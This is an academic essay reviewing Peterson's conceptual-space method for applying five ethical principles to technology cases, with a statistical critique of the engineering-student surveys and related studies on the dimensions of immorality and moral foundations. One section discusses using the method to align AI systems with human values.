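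In another experiment, 240 philosophers gave almost the same similarity ratings as the students. The regions also had about the same size and relative position, which Peterson takes as a sign that the results aren't arbitrary. The philosophers agreed less about which principle to use. Shea reports that only 41 percent of them applied sustainability to a climate change case that Peterson treats as a paradigm for that principle. Peterson suggests that this may be partly because many of them were Americans, who are generally skeptical about climate change. Shea doubts that professional philosophers share this skepticism. A simpler explanation is that many of them accept the science but see climate change as a question of fairness or of costs and benefits.

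The book also reports a third experiment. According to the publisher's description, as given by the bookseller Akademika, the three experiments involved over 1,000 people in total, so the third must have had at least 178. Peterson interprets the dimensions of the resulting maps roughly as freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea finds this plausible but would have liked more argument for it.

Shrader-Frechette (2017), in an earlier review of *The Ethics of Technology*, argues that the case descriptions steered people's answers. Each is only 100 to 200 words long. The greenhouse gas case contains a short quotation about rising emissions but nothing about which countries caused them and which will suffer most. The case about Germany's nuclear phase-out mentions the meltdowns at Fukushima but not the subsidies for nuclear power or who pays after an accident. Readers can only apply principles that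 the facts in the description bear on, so it is unsurprising that most chose sustainability for the greenhouse gas case and precaution for the nuclear one.

This would also explain why students and philosophers gave such similar ratings, since both groups read the same texts. Peterson could reply that a description with more facts is a different case and may belong elsewhere on the map. That is true, but then the experiments only show where people put a paragraph about climate change, not that climate policy as a whole falls under sustainability.

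### Does treating like cases alike produce a verdict?

Aristotle's rule requires only consistency. A manager who thinks it was right to launch *Challenger* and would approve every similar launch follows the rule. Verdicts about right and wrong must therefore come from the paradigm cases and the principles.

Verheyen and Peterson state two premises. The first is that if two cases are fully similar in all morally relevant aspects, a principle that applies to one also applies to the other. This is hard to deny, but real cases are rarely fully similar. The second premise is that people should analyze a case with the principle that has the most similar prototype. This doesn't follow from Aristotle's rule, and almost everything in the method depends on it.

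One difficulty is that the method assigns a principle even to cases far from every paradigm case, because the outer Voronoi regions extend without limit. Peterson accepts that such cases might be a reason to revise the list of principles. But users won't notice when they have come across one unless the method has a maximum distance beyond which it gives no answer.

Another difficulty is that nearly identical cases can be treated very differently if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Peterson writes that fairly similar cases should get fairly similar treatment. But on the map above, with *Challenger* as the only paradigm case for precaution, a case at (3.6, 4) falls under precaution and one at (3.7, 4) under cost-benefit, so the airline may have to ground the aircraft in one and keep it flying in the other. Using several paradigm cases for each principle helps, because it replaces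 one large jump in treatment with several smaller ones.

People who agree on which region a case falls in may still disagree about what is right. Shrader-Frechette points out that the principles contain words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair", which leave much of the moral question open. Two engineers can agree that the aircraft case resembles *Challenger* and that the precautionary principle applies, and still disagree about whether another week of tests is a reasonable measure. The principles also use the words "only if", so taken literally, each can show that an option is wrong but never that it is right. To approve of any option, Peterson must assume that an option is right if it satisfies the one principle that governs the case.

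Shrader-Frechette also objects to the treatment of conflicts. According to the book, when principles conflict, every option is somewhat wrong, and the agent may choose at random as long as each principle is given due weight. She asks why a conflict between the fossil fuel industry's cost-benefit arguments and climate scientists' appeals to fairness and precaution should make it somewhat wrong to halt climate change. Her objection is good if a conflict is just a disagreement between people, since one side may be mistaken, but it is weaker if the case actually lies between paradigm cases for different principles.

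Shea concludes that the weighing Peterson wanted to avoid returns in other forms, for example in disputes about which paradigm case is most similar. That seems right, but these disputes may be easier to make progress on. Someone who denies that the aircraft resembles *Challenger* can point to a difference, such as a backup sensor, and others can check whether it exists. It is less clear what would show that the precautionary principle has twice the weight of the cost-benefit principle.

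### Why these five principles?

Peterson claims that the five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient for analyzing ethical questions about technology. Lokhorst asks for a proof, and asks why there should be five principles when four or six would also divide a map into regions. Lokhorst also asks why Peterson chose these five and not, say, the maximin principle, under which people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. To Lokhorst, the five look like a list of topics currently fashionable in engineering ethics.

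Peterson answers that the list can be revised if people encounter cases that the five principles can't plausibly handle. This is reasonable, but then "sufficient" can only mean sufficient for the cases considered so far. The experiments couldn't test even that very well, because Peterson asked the students to choose among five principles, and such a survey can't reveal what a sixth would be.

Informed consent is an obvious candidate for an additional principle. Shrader-Frechette notes that Peterson's book does not cover it, although governments and companies impose many technological risks on people who never agreed to them, and that at most one of the 15 case descriptions involves a lack of consent to a health risk. Peterson could treat consent as part of autonomy. Whether that is adequate depends on how similar people find cases of missing consent to internet censorship, and the 15 cases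 include too few of them to test this.

Lokhorst suggests using factor analysis or principal component analysis to find out which principles matter. But these methods identify dimensions, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of principles. For example, five paradigm cases along a single line would produce five regions in one dimension. Checking whether the cases form separate clusters would be closer to what Lokhorst wants, but would require many more than ten cases.

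The answers depend on which principles are included, although Lokhorst also says that nothing depends on Peterson's claim because the geometry would work just as well with one principle more or fewer. Suppose we add a paradigm case for informed consent at (3, 6) to the example. It is only two units from the aircraft case, so the question becomes whether the airline told the passengers, rather than whether it took precautions. Each new principle applies to some cases that the old ones used to cover, so a designer who chooses the principles has considerable control over the outcome.

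### From "is" to "ought"

A survey provides facts about how people rate cases, and David Hume argued that nobody can derive what people ought to do from facts alone. Peterson denies attempting this. The statement that two cases are morally similar is a value judgment, and so is the statement that it was wrong to launch *Challenger*, so a conclusion about the aircraft that follows from them has moral premises. Readers who disagree with the students can make their own comparisons using the case descriptions in the book's appendix.

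This is a good answer for people who use their own ratings. But the students' ratings show only that the students consider these cases similar. To use those ratings to decide what an airline or a machine should do, we also have to assume that the average rating is usually close to the truth. Shrader-Frechette quotes Peterson as saying that most people probably get most comparisons approximately right. She also quotes a passage in which he declines to judge whether majority opinion is a good approximation of the morally correct opinion. She doubts that this is consistent with the claim that people can make more accurate moral decisions by comparing their answers with others'.

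The passages are consistent if Peterson believes that the majority is usually right but doesn't try to prove it. If so, anyone who applies the method to survey data has to defend that belief themselves. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. Gottfredson's students took marijuana offences less seriously than the raters of 1964 had. If there is a right answer, at least one group was wrong, and a larger sample from that group wouldn't have corrected the error.

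### A map for machines

In 2019 Peterson proposed the method as a way to align AI systems with human values. Computer scientists often describe such a system as trying to maximize a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Some moral views don't fit this format. For example, ordinary numbers can't express the view that one option is infinitely better than another. A system that followed Peterson's map would instead find the paradigm case most similar to its situation and apply the corresponding principle. The designers wouldn't have to specify a utility function in advance or decide which ethical theory is correct. Peterson leaves open whether some utility function could describe the system's choices afterwards.

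This advantage doesn't extend to the region covered by the cost-benefit principle, which requires an option whose net benefits are at least as great as those of every alternative. To apply the principle to safety improvements in cars, a machine has to measure injuries, deaths and money on one scale and find the option with the highest total. For practical purposes, that is a utility function. Peterson's method can confine it to one region, so that a machine deciding about censorship, for example, couldn't use economic benefits to justify an attack on people's freedom. This protection works only if the machine recognizes that the case is about censorship.

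The machine must therefore be able to place new cases on the map. For a decision about a new power plant, people could rate how similar it is to each of the paradigm cases, but a self-driving car has to act before anyone could give such ratings. Shrader-Frechette reports that the book suggests having computers make the comparisons, while Shea doubts that the method is suitable for such automatic use. If computers make the comparisons, someone has to check whether they match people's.

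In 2023 Peterson and Gärdenfors proposed measuring value alignment with conceptual spaces. Such a measure requires deciding which errors count. Suppose people place the aircraft case at (3, 4), with *Challenger* as the only paradigm case for precaution. One machine places it at (4, 4), an error of one unit, and wrongly applies cost-benefit. Another places it at (−3, −4), an error of ten units, and still applies precaution. Counting correct principles ranks the second machine higher, while comparing positions ranks the first higher. The choice of principle matters for this case, but a large error in position suggests that the machine may choose wrongly in other cases. A count of correct principles also depends on the choice of test cases, because a machine will make few mistakes if most test cases lie far from any boundary. A machine could also score perfectly on both measures without using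 the conceptual space when it acts.

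## The test on 475 engineering students

Peterson's method relies on asking people how similar two cases are from a moral point of view. Two reviewers of *The Ethics of Technology* doubt that this question has a definite meaning. Shrader-Frechette asks, "similarity with respect to what?" One person may compare two cases by how catastrophic their consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. They would then be using the same scale to answer different questions, so the average of their answers would measure nothing. Lokhorst raises the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that people might have in mind.

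Part of this objection is conceptual. Shrader-Frechette follows the philosopher Nelson Goodman in holding that it makes no sense to ask how similar two things are without saying in what respect. In the book, Peterson doubts that people could accurately compare cases along dimensions a researcher had fixed in advance. Shrader-Frechette replies that, if so, there is even less reason to trust their comparisons when nobody has named a dimension. But people can often tell that two faces are alike without knowing which features they have compared, so a question about similarity can be meaningful even if it doesn't specify a respect. It is an empirical question whether different people have the same thing in mind when they answer, and Verheyen and Peterson tried to settle it with a new survey in 2020.

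### The survey

The 475 students were taking a mandatory course in engineering ethics at Texas A&M and got course credit for completing the survey. In Peterson's earlier experiment, the average student had rated only a few pairs of cases. This time every student rated all 45 pairs, so Verheyen and Peterson could also compare one student's ratings with another's.

The researchers chose two cases for each of Peterson's five principles and tried to avoid superficial similarities between the two. Each case description ended with a question about whether something was morally right. For each pair, students answered the question "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?" on a seven-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". The researchers told them to ignore accidental factual, physical and historical similarities, but did not say what to compare instead.

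In a separate task, the students chose which of the five principles should be applied to each case, or none of them. In Survey A they did this before rating the pairs, and in Survey B afterwards. If the ratings reflected the principles only in Survey A, the likely reason would be that the students had just read the definitions. The table shows how many chose the principle that Verheyen and Peterson had intended:

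| Case | Intended principle | Chose it in Survey A | Chose it in Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which car safety improvements to make first | Cost-benefit | 58% | 68% |
| Spending more on cutting CO₂ than the damage it prevents | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% |
| *Challenger* launch | Precaution | 86% | 82% |
| Banning a solvent that may cause cancer | Precaution | 86% | 79% |
| Reservoir to protect water resources in Florida | Sustainability | 75% | 76% |
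| Expanding biofuels | Sustainability | 73% | 76% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Texas overriding a town's ban on fracking | Autonomy | 69% | 78% |
| Subsidizing broadband in North Dakota | Fairness | 65% | 66% |
| No compensation for villagers near a SpaceX launchpad | Fairness | 62% | 59% |

Verheyen and Peterson removed 46 of the 219 students who completed Survey A and 37 of the 256 who completed Survey B. These students had failed an attention check, had not understood the instructions, or said their effort was too poor for their answers to be used. That left 392 students, 173 for Survey A and 219 for Survey B. They took a median of 26 minutes, less than half a minute per question even if we ignore the time they spent reading the cases. The researchers collected no personal data, but 78 percent of the students they invited were men and most were between 18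 and 25.

### Two similar maps

Verheyen and Peterson averaged the ratings within each survey and drew maps in two and three dimensions, using interval scaling. They compared the stress of each map with the stress of 10,000 tables of random numbers. Their threshold was three standard deviations below the random average:

| Dimensions | Stress, Survey A | Stress, Survey B | Average stress of random data | Threshold |
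|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .155 | .167 | .235 | .174 |
| 3 | .088 | .088 | .140 | .092 |

All four maps narrowly beat the threshold and passed permutation tests with p-values below .001, so the averages clearly contain some structure.

Verheyen and Peterson rotated the maps of the two surveys to match and found that the cases were arranged similarly. They give no figure for the match, though one is needed because even random maps of ten points look somewhat alike after such fitting. Correlating the 45 averages from Survey A with those from Survey B would have been a simple check that required no map. But fitting does not easily explain why, in three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lie close together in both surveys. There are 945 ways to divide ten cases into five pairs, so chance is very unlikely to have produced the intended division twice.

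According to Verheyen and Peterson, the cases can only have ended up in these pairs because students noticed what the cases had in common morally. But students could also have matched them by their wording. The fracking case mentions the property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom" twice, which is almost exactly how the autonomy principle is defined, and the censorship case also includes a question about limiting people's freedom. Both cost-benefit cases give amounts in dollars. A description has to include the facts that make a principle relevant, so some overlap is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to repeat the principle's words. Students in Survey B could have matched cases this way even though they hadn't yet seen the definitions when they rated the pairs.

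Verheyen and Peterson also say the students in Survey B had no previous exposure to the principles, but their only support for this is the order of the tasks. The students were taking a course in engineering ethics, and Lokhorst had described the five principles as well known to students of that field.

### Reliable averages from people who disagree

The reliability of the average ratings was .99 in both surveys. This figure estimates how strongly the averages would correlate with those from another, equally large group of similar students. Yet when Verheyen and Peterson compared the ratings of individual students in pairs, the average correlation was only .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B.

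Both can be true because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person. Suppose every student's ratings consist of a part that all students share and a part that is their own, whether it comes from unusual views or from carelessness. If we add up the ratings of many students, the shared parts accumulate, while the individual parts point in different directions and largely cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters whose ratings correlate at r:

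reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 22 raters and r = .23, the numerator is 22 × .23 = 5.06 and the denominator is 1 + 21 × .23 = 5.83, so the reliability is .87. Verheyen and Peterson drew a thousand random samples of 22 students from Survey B and got an average of .86. The formula gives these values for other numbers of raters:

| Raters | r = .05 | r = .23 | r = .29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | .23 | .29 |
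| 6 | .24 | .64 | .71 |
| 22 | .54 | .87 | .90 |
| 80 | .81 | .96 | .97 |
| 200 | .91 | .98 | .99 |

Even if 200 people hardly agreed, with an average correlation of .05 between them, their averaged judgments would have a reliability of .91. The .99 therefore mainly reflects the sample size. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, criticized the same confusion in research on facial attractiveness. Psychologists had concluded from high reliabilities that people largely share the same taste in faces, but the average ratings of 80 judges reach a reliability of .90 even when the judges' individual ratings correlate at only .10.

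We can also use r to estimate how well the group's average predicts one student's ratings. When the group is large, the correlation between the two is about the square root of r, which is .54 in Survey A and .48 in Survey B. The average therefore accounts for only 23 to 29 percent of the variance in a typical student's ratings, although it would predict the average ratings of another two hundred engineering students at Texas A&M very well.

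### What an average can hide

Suppose Shrader-Frechette is right, and half of 200 students compare cases by the risk of catastrophe while the other half compare them by fairness. Suppose also that two students' ratings correlate at .5 within each half and not at all between the halves. The average correlation is then .25, which falls between the values for the two surveys, and the reliability is .99. Another sample with the same mix of students would produce the same averages. So we would expect the reliability that Verheyen and Peterson cite against the objection even if the objection were correct.

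An average of this kind can also place a case where nobody would put it. Imagine a new dam that could burst and flood a village that gets none of its electricity. Students rate how similar it is to three of the cases, with 7 meaning "very similar":

| Compared with | Students who think of catastrophe | Students who think of fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* launch (precaution) | 7 | 1 | 4 |
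| Broadband in North Dakota (fairness) | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Fracking ban (autonomy) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Half of the students would apply the precautionary principle and half the fairness principle. The averages place the dam closest to the fracking case, so Peterson's method would apply the autonomy principle, which none of the students would have chosen.

Low stress doesn't rule this out either. Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994), in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, warn that averaging changes the structure of similarity data. Averaged ratings often fit a scaling model very well even when the model doesn't fit any individual's ratings.

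To look at individuals, Verheyen and Peterson used individual differences scaling, which gives everyone the same map but uses personal weights to stretch or shrink its dimensions. The shared maps closely resembled those drawn from the averages. Nobody's weights were close to zero, which Verheyen and Peterson take to mean that everyone's ratings had at least some relation to the shared map. This test is too easy to pass, because someone who answered at random would also get weights well above zero. Distances and dissimilarities are all positive numbers, so a map of roughly the right size fits even random ratings better than one shrunk to a point.

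Each student's stress value would be more informative, but Verheyen and Peterson report only how these values relate to the choice of principles. Students who more often chose a principle other than the intended one fitted the shared map worse, with correlations between .26 and .35. Perhaps these students thought about the cases differently, but carelessness would produce the same correlations, because a student who clicks at random will choose odd principles and give odd ratings.

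The students also disagreed considerably about which principles to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was .44 in Survey A and .47 in Survey B. Only 9 percent chose the intended principle for all ten cases, but that is more than the roughly 3 percent we would expect if each student's choices were unrelated to one another. Some students, then, consistently saw the cases as Verheyen and Peterson did, either because they shared the researchers' moral outlook or because they read more carefully.

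### Different standards or just noise?

The low correlations between students don't prove that Shrader-Frechette is right, because they could also be due to random error. Researchers would have to ask the same people twice to find out. Hönekopp explains why with an imaginary experiment in which two judges' ratings of faces correlate at .40, and each judge's ratings also correlate at .40 with that judge's own ratings on another occasion. In that case, the judges share everything that is stable in their ratings and differ only because of random error.

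The same reasoning applies to the engineering students, whose ratings correlated at about .26, the midpoint of the two surveys. If students who repeated the survey agreed with their own earlier ratings at .30, about 87 percent of the stable variation would be shared, and the objection would largely fail. If they agreed at .80, only about a third would be shared, and the rest would reflect personal standards. Hönekopp had people rate faces repeatedly in three experiments and found that private taste mattered about as much as shared taste.

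As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a retest for moral similarity, but there are retests of moral verdicts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was .66 on average. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 percent of people switched between saying that the person should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not.

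We can't just put .66 into the calculation above. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated their correlation across people who answered the same dilemma twice, so someone who is strict on both occasions raises it. The figure for the students comes from correlating two people's ratings across 45 pairs, so it is unaffected by whether one of them gives higher ratings overall. Similarity ratings may also be less stable than verdicts, since few people have thought about how much a solvent ban resembles a rocket launch.

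Two studies of who should receive a donated kidney give some idea of when people change their moral answers. Both gave people the same choice between two patients several times, with the information in a different order. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks with samples of 30 and 82 people. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time when the choice was controversial, but in the larger sample at most 1 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed 6 to 20 percent of the time, mostly when each patient had several advantages. These rates are not small, since random answers would change at most half the time.

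Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models' predictions agreed. Some people must have changed how they decided, because pure noise wouldn't grow with time. A retest of similarity ratings after a single week therefore couldn't separate careless answers from changes of mind. Researchers would need to repeat the ratings at least once within the same session and again some weeks later.

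### Five regions from ten cases

Even if we only care about the group, the maps support Peterson's theory less strongly than their stress values suggest. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases don't form separate regions. Students often confused the two principles. In the SpaceX case, 17 percent chose autonomy in Survey A and 23 percent in Survey B. Verheyen and Peterson accept that one could take this as a reason to have four principles instead of five, but they think it would be hard to formulate one principle that covers both autonomy and fairness and nothing else.

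The five regions separate only in three dimensions, for which ten cases are too few by the usual rule of thumb. Ten points in three dimensions have 30 coordinates, but six of these only set the map's position and rotation, which don't affect the distances. The program can therefore adjust 24 numbers to fit 45 averages, compared with 17 in two dimensions. The students' ratings fitted better than random tables did with the same number of dimensions, so the structure as a whole isn't just a result of adding dimensions. But the position of any single case could still be quite inaccurate. Verheyen and Peterson could have checked this by leaving out one case at a time.

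They also tried leaving out half the cases, keeping one of the two for each of the five principles, which can be done in 32 ways. Most of the resulting maps failed the permutation test, in both surveys and with either number of dimensions. Ratings from a separate group of 204 students in the same course, who rated only five cases, led to a similar conclusion. Verheyen and Peterson infer that the structure is mostly local, meaning it comes from the similarity between the two cases for each principle rather than from how the principles are arranged relative to each other.

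This failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because five points are easy to fit. The program can adjust seven numbers in two dimensions, or nine in three, to fit ten dissimilarities. Shuffled tables then fit nearly as well as real ones, so a real pattern could easily go undetected. There is also some evidence of a wider pattern. Verheyen and Peterson made another map using only the students' choices of principles, counting two cases as similar if a student had applied the same principle to both. Its overall arrangement closely resembled that of the similarity maps, so the longer distances seem to reflect, at least partly, which principles people find hard to tell apart.

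Verheyen and Peterson found that their maps reproduced small dissimilarities better than large ones. This is a problem for Peterson's method because a difficult new case will usually lie between the paradigm cases of different principles, so classifying it depends on the longer distances. Knowing that the two precaution cases are close together doesn't help to decide whether the new case belongs under precaution or cost-benefit.

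Verheyen and Peterson also use the ratings to argue that people don't judge by a single principle such as John Stuart Mill's principle of utility or Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. They reason that people who did would rate all cases that satisfy the principle as fully similar to each other and as maximally dissimilar to all cases that violate it. This doesn't follow for Mill's principle, because someone who cares only about utility could judge how similar two cases are by comparing how much good or harm is at stake in each, which would produce many intermediate ratings.

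### How many raters a map needs

Because individual students differed so much, small groups often failed to produce a usable map. Verheyen and Peterson drew 100 random samples of each of several sizes and counted how many failed the stress test, the permutation test or both:

| Students in sample | Survey A, 2 dimensions | Survey B, 2 dimensions | Survey A, 3 dimensions | Survey B, 3 dimensions |
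|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

Samples of about 20 had an average reliability of almost .9, which many psychologists would regard as excellent, yet between 30 and 50 percent of them failed. High reliability means that the averages are repeatable, but repeatable averages may still not fit on a map with two or three dimensions. This may also be why samples from Survey A failed more often, even though its students agreed with each other slightly more.

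For ten cases of this kind, a researcher should probably recruit at least 80 people, and more if the map has three dimensions. The number will differ for other cases and raters. Forsyth and Pope had only five to seven students for each map. Those students took far longer and may have answered more consistently, but if they agreed with each other no more than the engineering students did, their averages had a reliability of about .6 to .7.

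### What remains of the objection

Verheyen and Peterson have shown that the averages are not random. Students who hadn't yet read the principles in the survey grouped the cases in largely the same way as students who had, and the groupings matched the principles that most students chose. Shrader-Frechette and Lokhorst were wrong if they thought that unspecified similarity ratings would produce only a jumble.

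But Shrader-Frechette's main claim was that different people use different standards, and the survey doesn't settle whether they do. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the map to decide which principle applies to a new case, because if standards differ, the average could be a compromise that nobody accepts. It matters much less to someone who only wants to predict the average ratings of a similar group.

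Researchers could learn more without a retest. Verheyen and Peterson have published their data, so anyone could use half of the 45 pairs to sort the students into groups with similar ratings, then check whether members of the same group also agree more than usual on the other half. If they do, the students differ in their standards and not just in how carelessly they answered. A new survey could ask some people to rate how similar the cases are in their risk of catastrophe, others to rate how similar they are in fairness, and a third group to rate their moral similarity without further instruction. Comparing the answers would show which respects people have in mind when nobody specifies one.

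No independent team seems to have replicated the survey. Peterson worked on all the studies of these five principles, and most of the participants were students at one university in Texas.

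## What the dimensions mean: two studies of immoral acts

Verheyen and Peterson chose their ten cases to represent five principles, so they mainly tested whether students would notice those principles. Reid and Happaney (2024), in *Multiple dimensions of immorality*, wanted to know which attributes people use unprompted. They identified 56 immoral acts, including genocide, slavery and child sex abuse, and had people sort them into piles by similarity. Scaling the results needed three dimensions to represent the similarities between the acts.

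Fifty-six acts are plenty for a three-dimensional map, but it is harder to say what the dimensions mean.

### Naming dimensions by regression

An ordinary map has no fixed axes, so Reid and Happaney looked for attributes that vary systematically across it. For each attribute, regression finds the coefficients b that best predict an act's average rating from its three coordinates:

rating of act i = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + b₃xᵢ₃ + error

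If the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ for forgivability are 3, 4 and 0, forgivability increases fastest in the direction that goes three units along the first axis for every four along the second. It does not depend on an act's position along the third axis.

Reid and Happaney did this in two rounds. In the first, similarity was related to how common, forgivable, legal and objective the acts are. In moral psychology, objectivity usually means how far people regard an act's wrongness as a fact rather than an opinion. In the second, an act's position on the map was related to how harmful people think it is and how much anger and disgust it provokes.

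That makes seven attributes for three dimensions, so some of them must overlap. Whatever the data, the ratings the map predicts for at least two of them must correlate at .57 or more, positively or negatively. Two attributes could also overlap much more than that. If the coefficients for harmfulness were −4, −3 and 0, harmfulness would rise in almost the opposite direction to forgivability. The predicted ratings for the two would correlate at −.96 if the acts were equally spread out along uncorrelated axes, so "forgivable" would mean much the same as "harmless". Several of the seven attributes probably reflect how bad an act is, since people tend to find very harmful acts infuriating and hard to forgive.

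Regression also can't show which attribute people had in mind. If harmful acts are usually illegal, people who sort acts by harm will produce a map on which legality varies systematically too. And regression can only find attributes the researchers thought to ask about.

An attribute that people use to sort immoral acts may not affect how wrong they judge the acts to be. Someone might put gossip and white lies in one pile because everybody does them, without thinking that being common makes an act less wrong. Forgas also found commonness on his map of crimes, so people do seem to notice how common a wrong is, but his finding doesn't show whether this affects how wrong they think it is.

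In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people recruited online each read one of 40 stories, about half of them about good deeds. They rated how good or bad the action was and how strongly they felt each of five emotions. Their moral judgments were strongly related to anger but not to disgust. This is compatible with Reid and Happaney's findings, because disgust could lead people to group incest with cannibalism, and so affect the map, even if it has little to do with how wrong they think each one is.

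The attribute ratings can also be misleading. In the nine experiments of *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, people using ordinary rating scales judged a humiliating prank to be as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse. People apparently rate an act relative to whatever they compare it with, and a prank can be terrible compared with other pranks. The effect disappeared when people judged each act against an explicit benchmark. Researchers who use ratings to name dimensions should therefore have the same people rate all the acts, or at least give everyone the same benchmark. Otherwise genocide and gossip may end up on different scales, and the regression will point in the wrong direction.

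### Moral foundations theory

Reid and Happaney looked for attributes that acts have to different degrees. Other psychologists think that wrongs come in distinct kinds. The best-known theory of this sort is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It holds that people are prepared to respond intuitively to certain patterns of behaviour, and that cultures build different virtues on these intuitions. Haidt and Joseph began with four foundations. Later work added loyalty and, more tentatively, liberty:

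| Foundation | Group | An act that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Driving past an injured man on an empty road |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Edging out another person in a long line |
| Liberty | Individualizing | Forcing a daughter to enroll as a pre-med student |
| Loyalty | Binding | Making critical comments about one's home country |
| Authority | Binding | Calling the boss an "idiot" in an email |
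| Purity | Binding | Looking at deviant pornography |

The individualizing foundations protect people's rights and welfare, while the binding ones hold groups together by limiting what members may do and giving them roles to fulfil. The main evidence for this division comes from what people say they value. Those who care a lot about fairness usually also care a lot about preventing harm, and those who value loyalty usually also value authority and purity. The correlations between these two sets of values are much weaker.

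### Predicting one wrong from another

The examples in the table come from *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, in which Landy and Bartels (2017) asked whether ordinary people also group wrongs this way. They borrowed a method from research on how people think about animals. When people are told that robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter, they think sparrows are more likely than geese to use it too, presumably because they see sparrows as more similar to robins. Landy and Bartels reasoned that if people see unfairness and disloyalty as related, they should likewise expect an unfair person to be disloyal.

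Landy and Bartels first had 1,267 people judge 244 descriptions of behaviour, then chose seven violations of each of the six foundations. They matched the six sets on average wrongness (5.20 to 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9) because people might otherwise have predicted one act from another by how wrong the acts were, regardless of kind. They also added seven breaches of etiquette, such as bumping into someone without apologizing, and seven acts with no moral significance, such as parasailing.

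In the main study, 372 Americans recruited online each answered 64 questions. A typical one told them that a person had edged out somebody in a line and asked how likely this person was to drive past an injured man, from 0 to 100 percent. Landy and Bartels averaged the answers in both directions, from unfairness to lack of care and back, to get a measure of how related two kinds of act are:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Etiquette | Liberty | Purity | Non-moral |
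|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60% | 52% | 52% | 56% | 53% | 45% | 37% | 38% |
| Fairness | | 63% | 55% | 57% | 53% | 46% | 35% | 42% |
| Loyalty | | | 61% | 55% | 45% | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| Authority | | | | 68% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| Etiquette | | | | | 57% | 41% | 36% | 41% |
| Liberty | | | | | | 60% | 28% | 37% |
| Purity | | | | | | | 36% | 32% |
| Non-moral | | | | | | | | 54% |

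Hierarchical clustering turns such a table into a tree. It joins the two most closely related kinds and treats them as a single item, whose relatedness to any other kind is the average of theirs. It then joins the next closest two, and continues until only one item is left. Applied directly to these percentages, it joins authority and fairness first, at 57, then adds loyalty at 55, care at 53 and etiquette at 52. Liberty joins at 42, non-moral acts at just under 40 and purity at 34. Landy and Bartels clustered whole rows of the table rather than single percentages, but the first five kinds also came together early in their analysis.

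They concluded that people distinguish three categories of wrong: liberty, purity, and a large one containing everything else, which they called "propriety". These categories don't match the division between individualizing and binding foundations, because propriety includes care and fairness, which are individualizing, as well as two of the binding foundations, loyalty and authority.

Landy and Bartels also checked whether their participants agreed enough for a shared tree to make sense. In a factor analysis across participants, the first factor was 4.77 times as large as the second, above the usual threshold of 3 for consensus. But it explained only about 22 percent of the variance in the answers, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly .2 between two participants, slightly below the figures for Verheyen and Peterson's engineering students. Some of the disagreement is due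 to the design, because two participants who answered a question about fairness and care usually saw different acts. Age, sex, ethnicity, education and politics hardly predicted whose answers fitted the new tree better, with 3 of 40 tests significant, about as many as expected by chance.

### Related wrongs or just common ones?

According to the table, purity violations are less related to other wrongs than parasailing is. This odd result suggests that the measure reflects something besides relatedness.

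The likely cause is how common the acts are. People had rated the purity violations as the least frequent, followed by the liberty violations. If someone is unlikely to look at deviant pornography whatever else they have done, every percentage involving purity will be low. In the extreme case, participants would ignore what they knew about the person and report only how common the second act is. The relatedness of two kinds of violation would then be the average of their two rates. With rates of 60 percent for authority, 52 for care, fairness and loyalty, 36 for liberty and 20 for purity, these averages come within three points of the actual figures for 13 of the 15 pairs of different foundations. The exceptions are liberty with authority and liberty with loyalty, which are 8 and 5 points below their averages. So people seem to see a contrast between defying a group and oppressing others,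 but the rest of the tree could largely be a ranking of wrongs by frequency.

Participants gave some weight to the first act. Knowing that someone had violated a foundation made them expect more violations of the same one, and for every foundation the figure is at least eight points above the rate.

Landy and Bartels replied to this objection that if frequency explained the results, purity and liberty would be close together on a map, as the two rare kinds, but they were far apart. This reply fails because they measured relatedness by averaging two rates. The two rare kinds would have the lowest average, so frequency would make them the least related pair, which is what purity and liberty are.

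They answer this better with another experiment, in which 367 people also judged how likely a person they knew nothing about was to commit each act. Subtracting this baseline shows how much learning of the first act changed people's estimates. A wrong from the same category raised the estimate by 13.3 points on average, and a wrong from a different category raised it by 3.6. The figures were 11.6 and 5.3 with the categories of moral foundations theory, so the new tree did somewhat better. Both sets of figures include pairs of acts that violate the same foundation, and the two trees classify those pairs alike.

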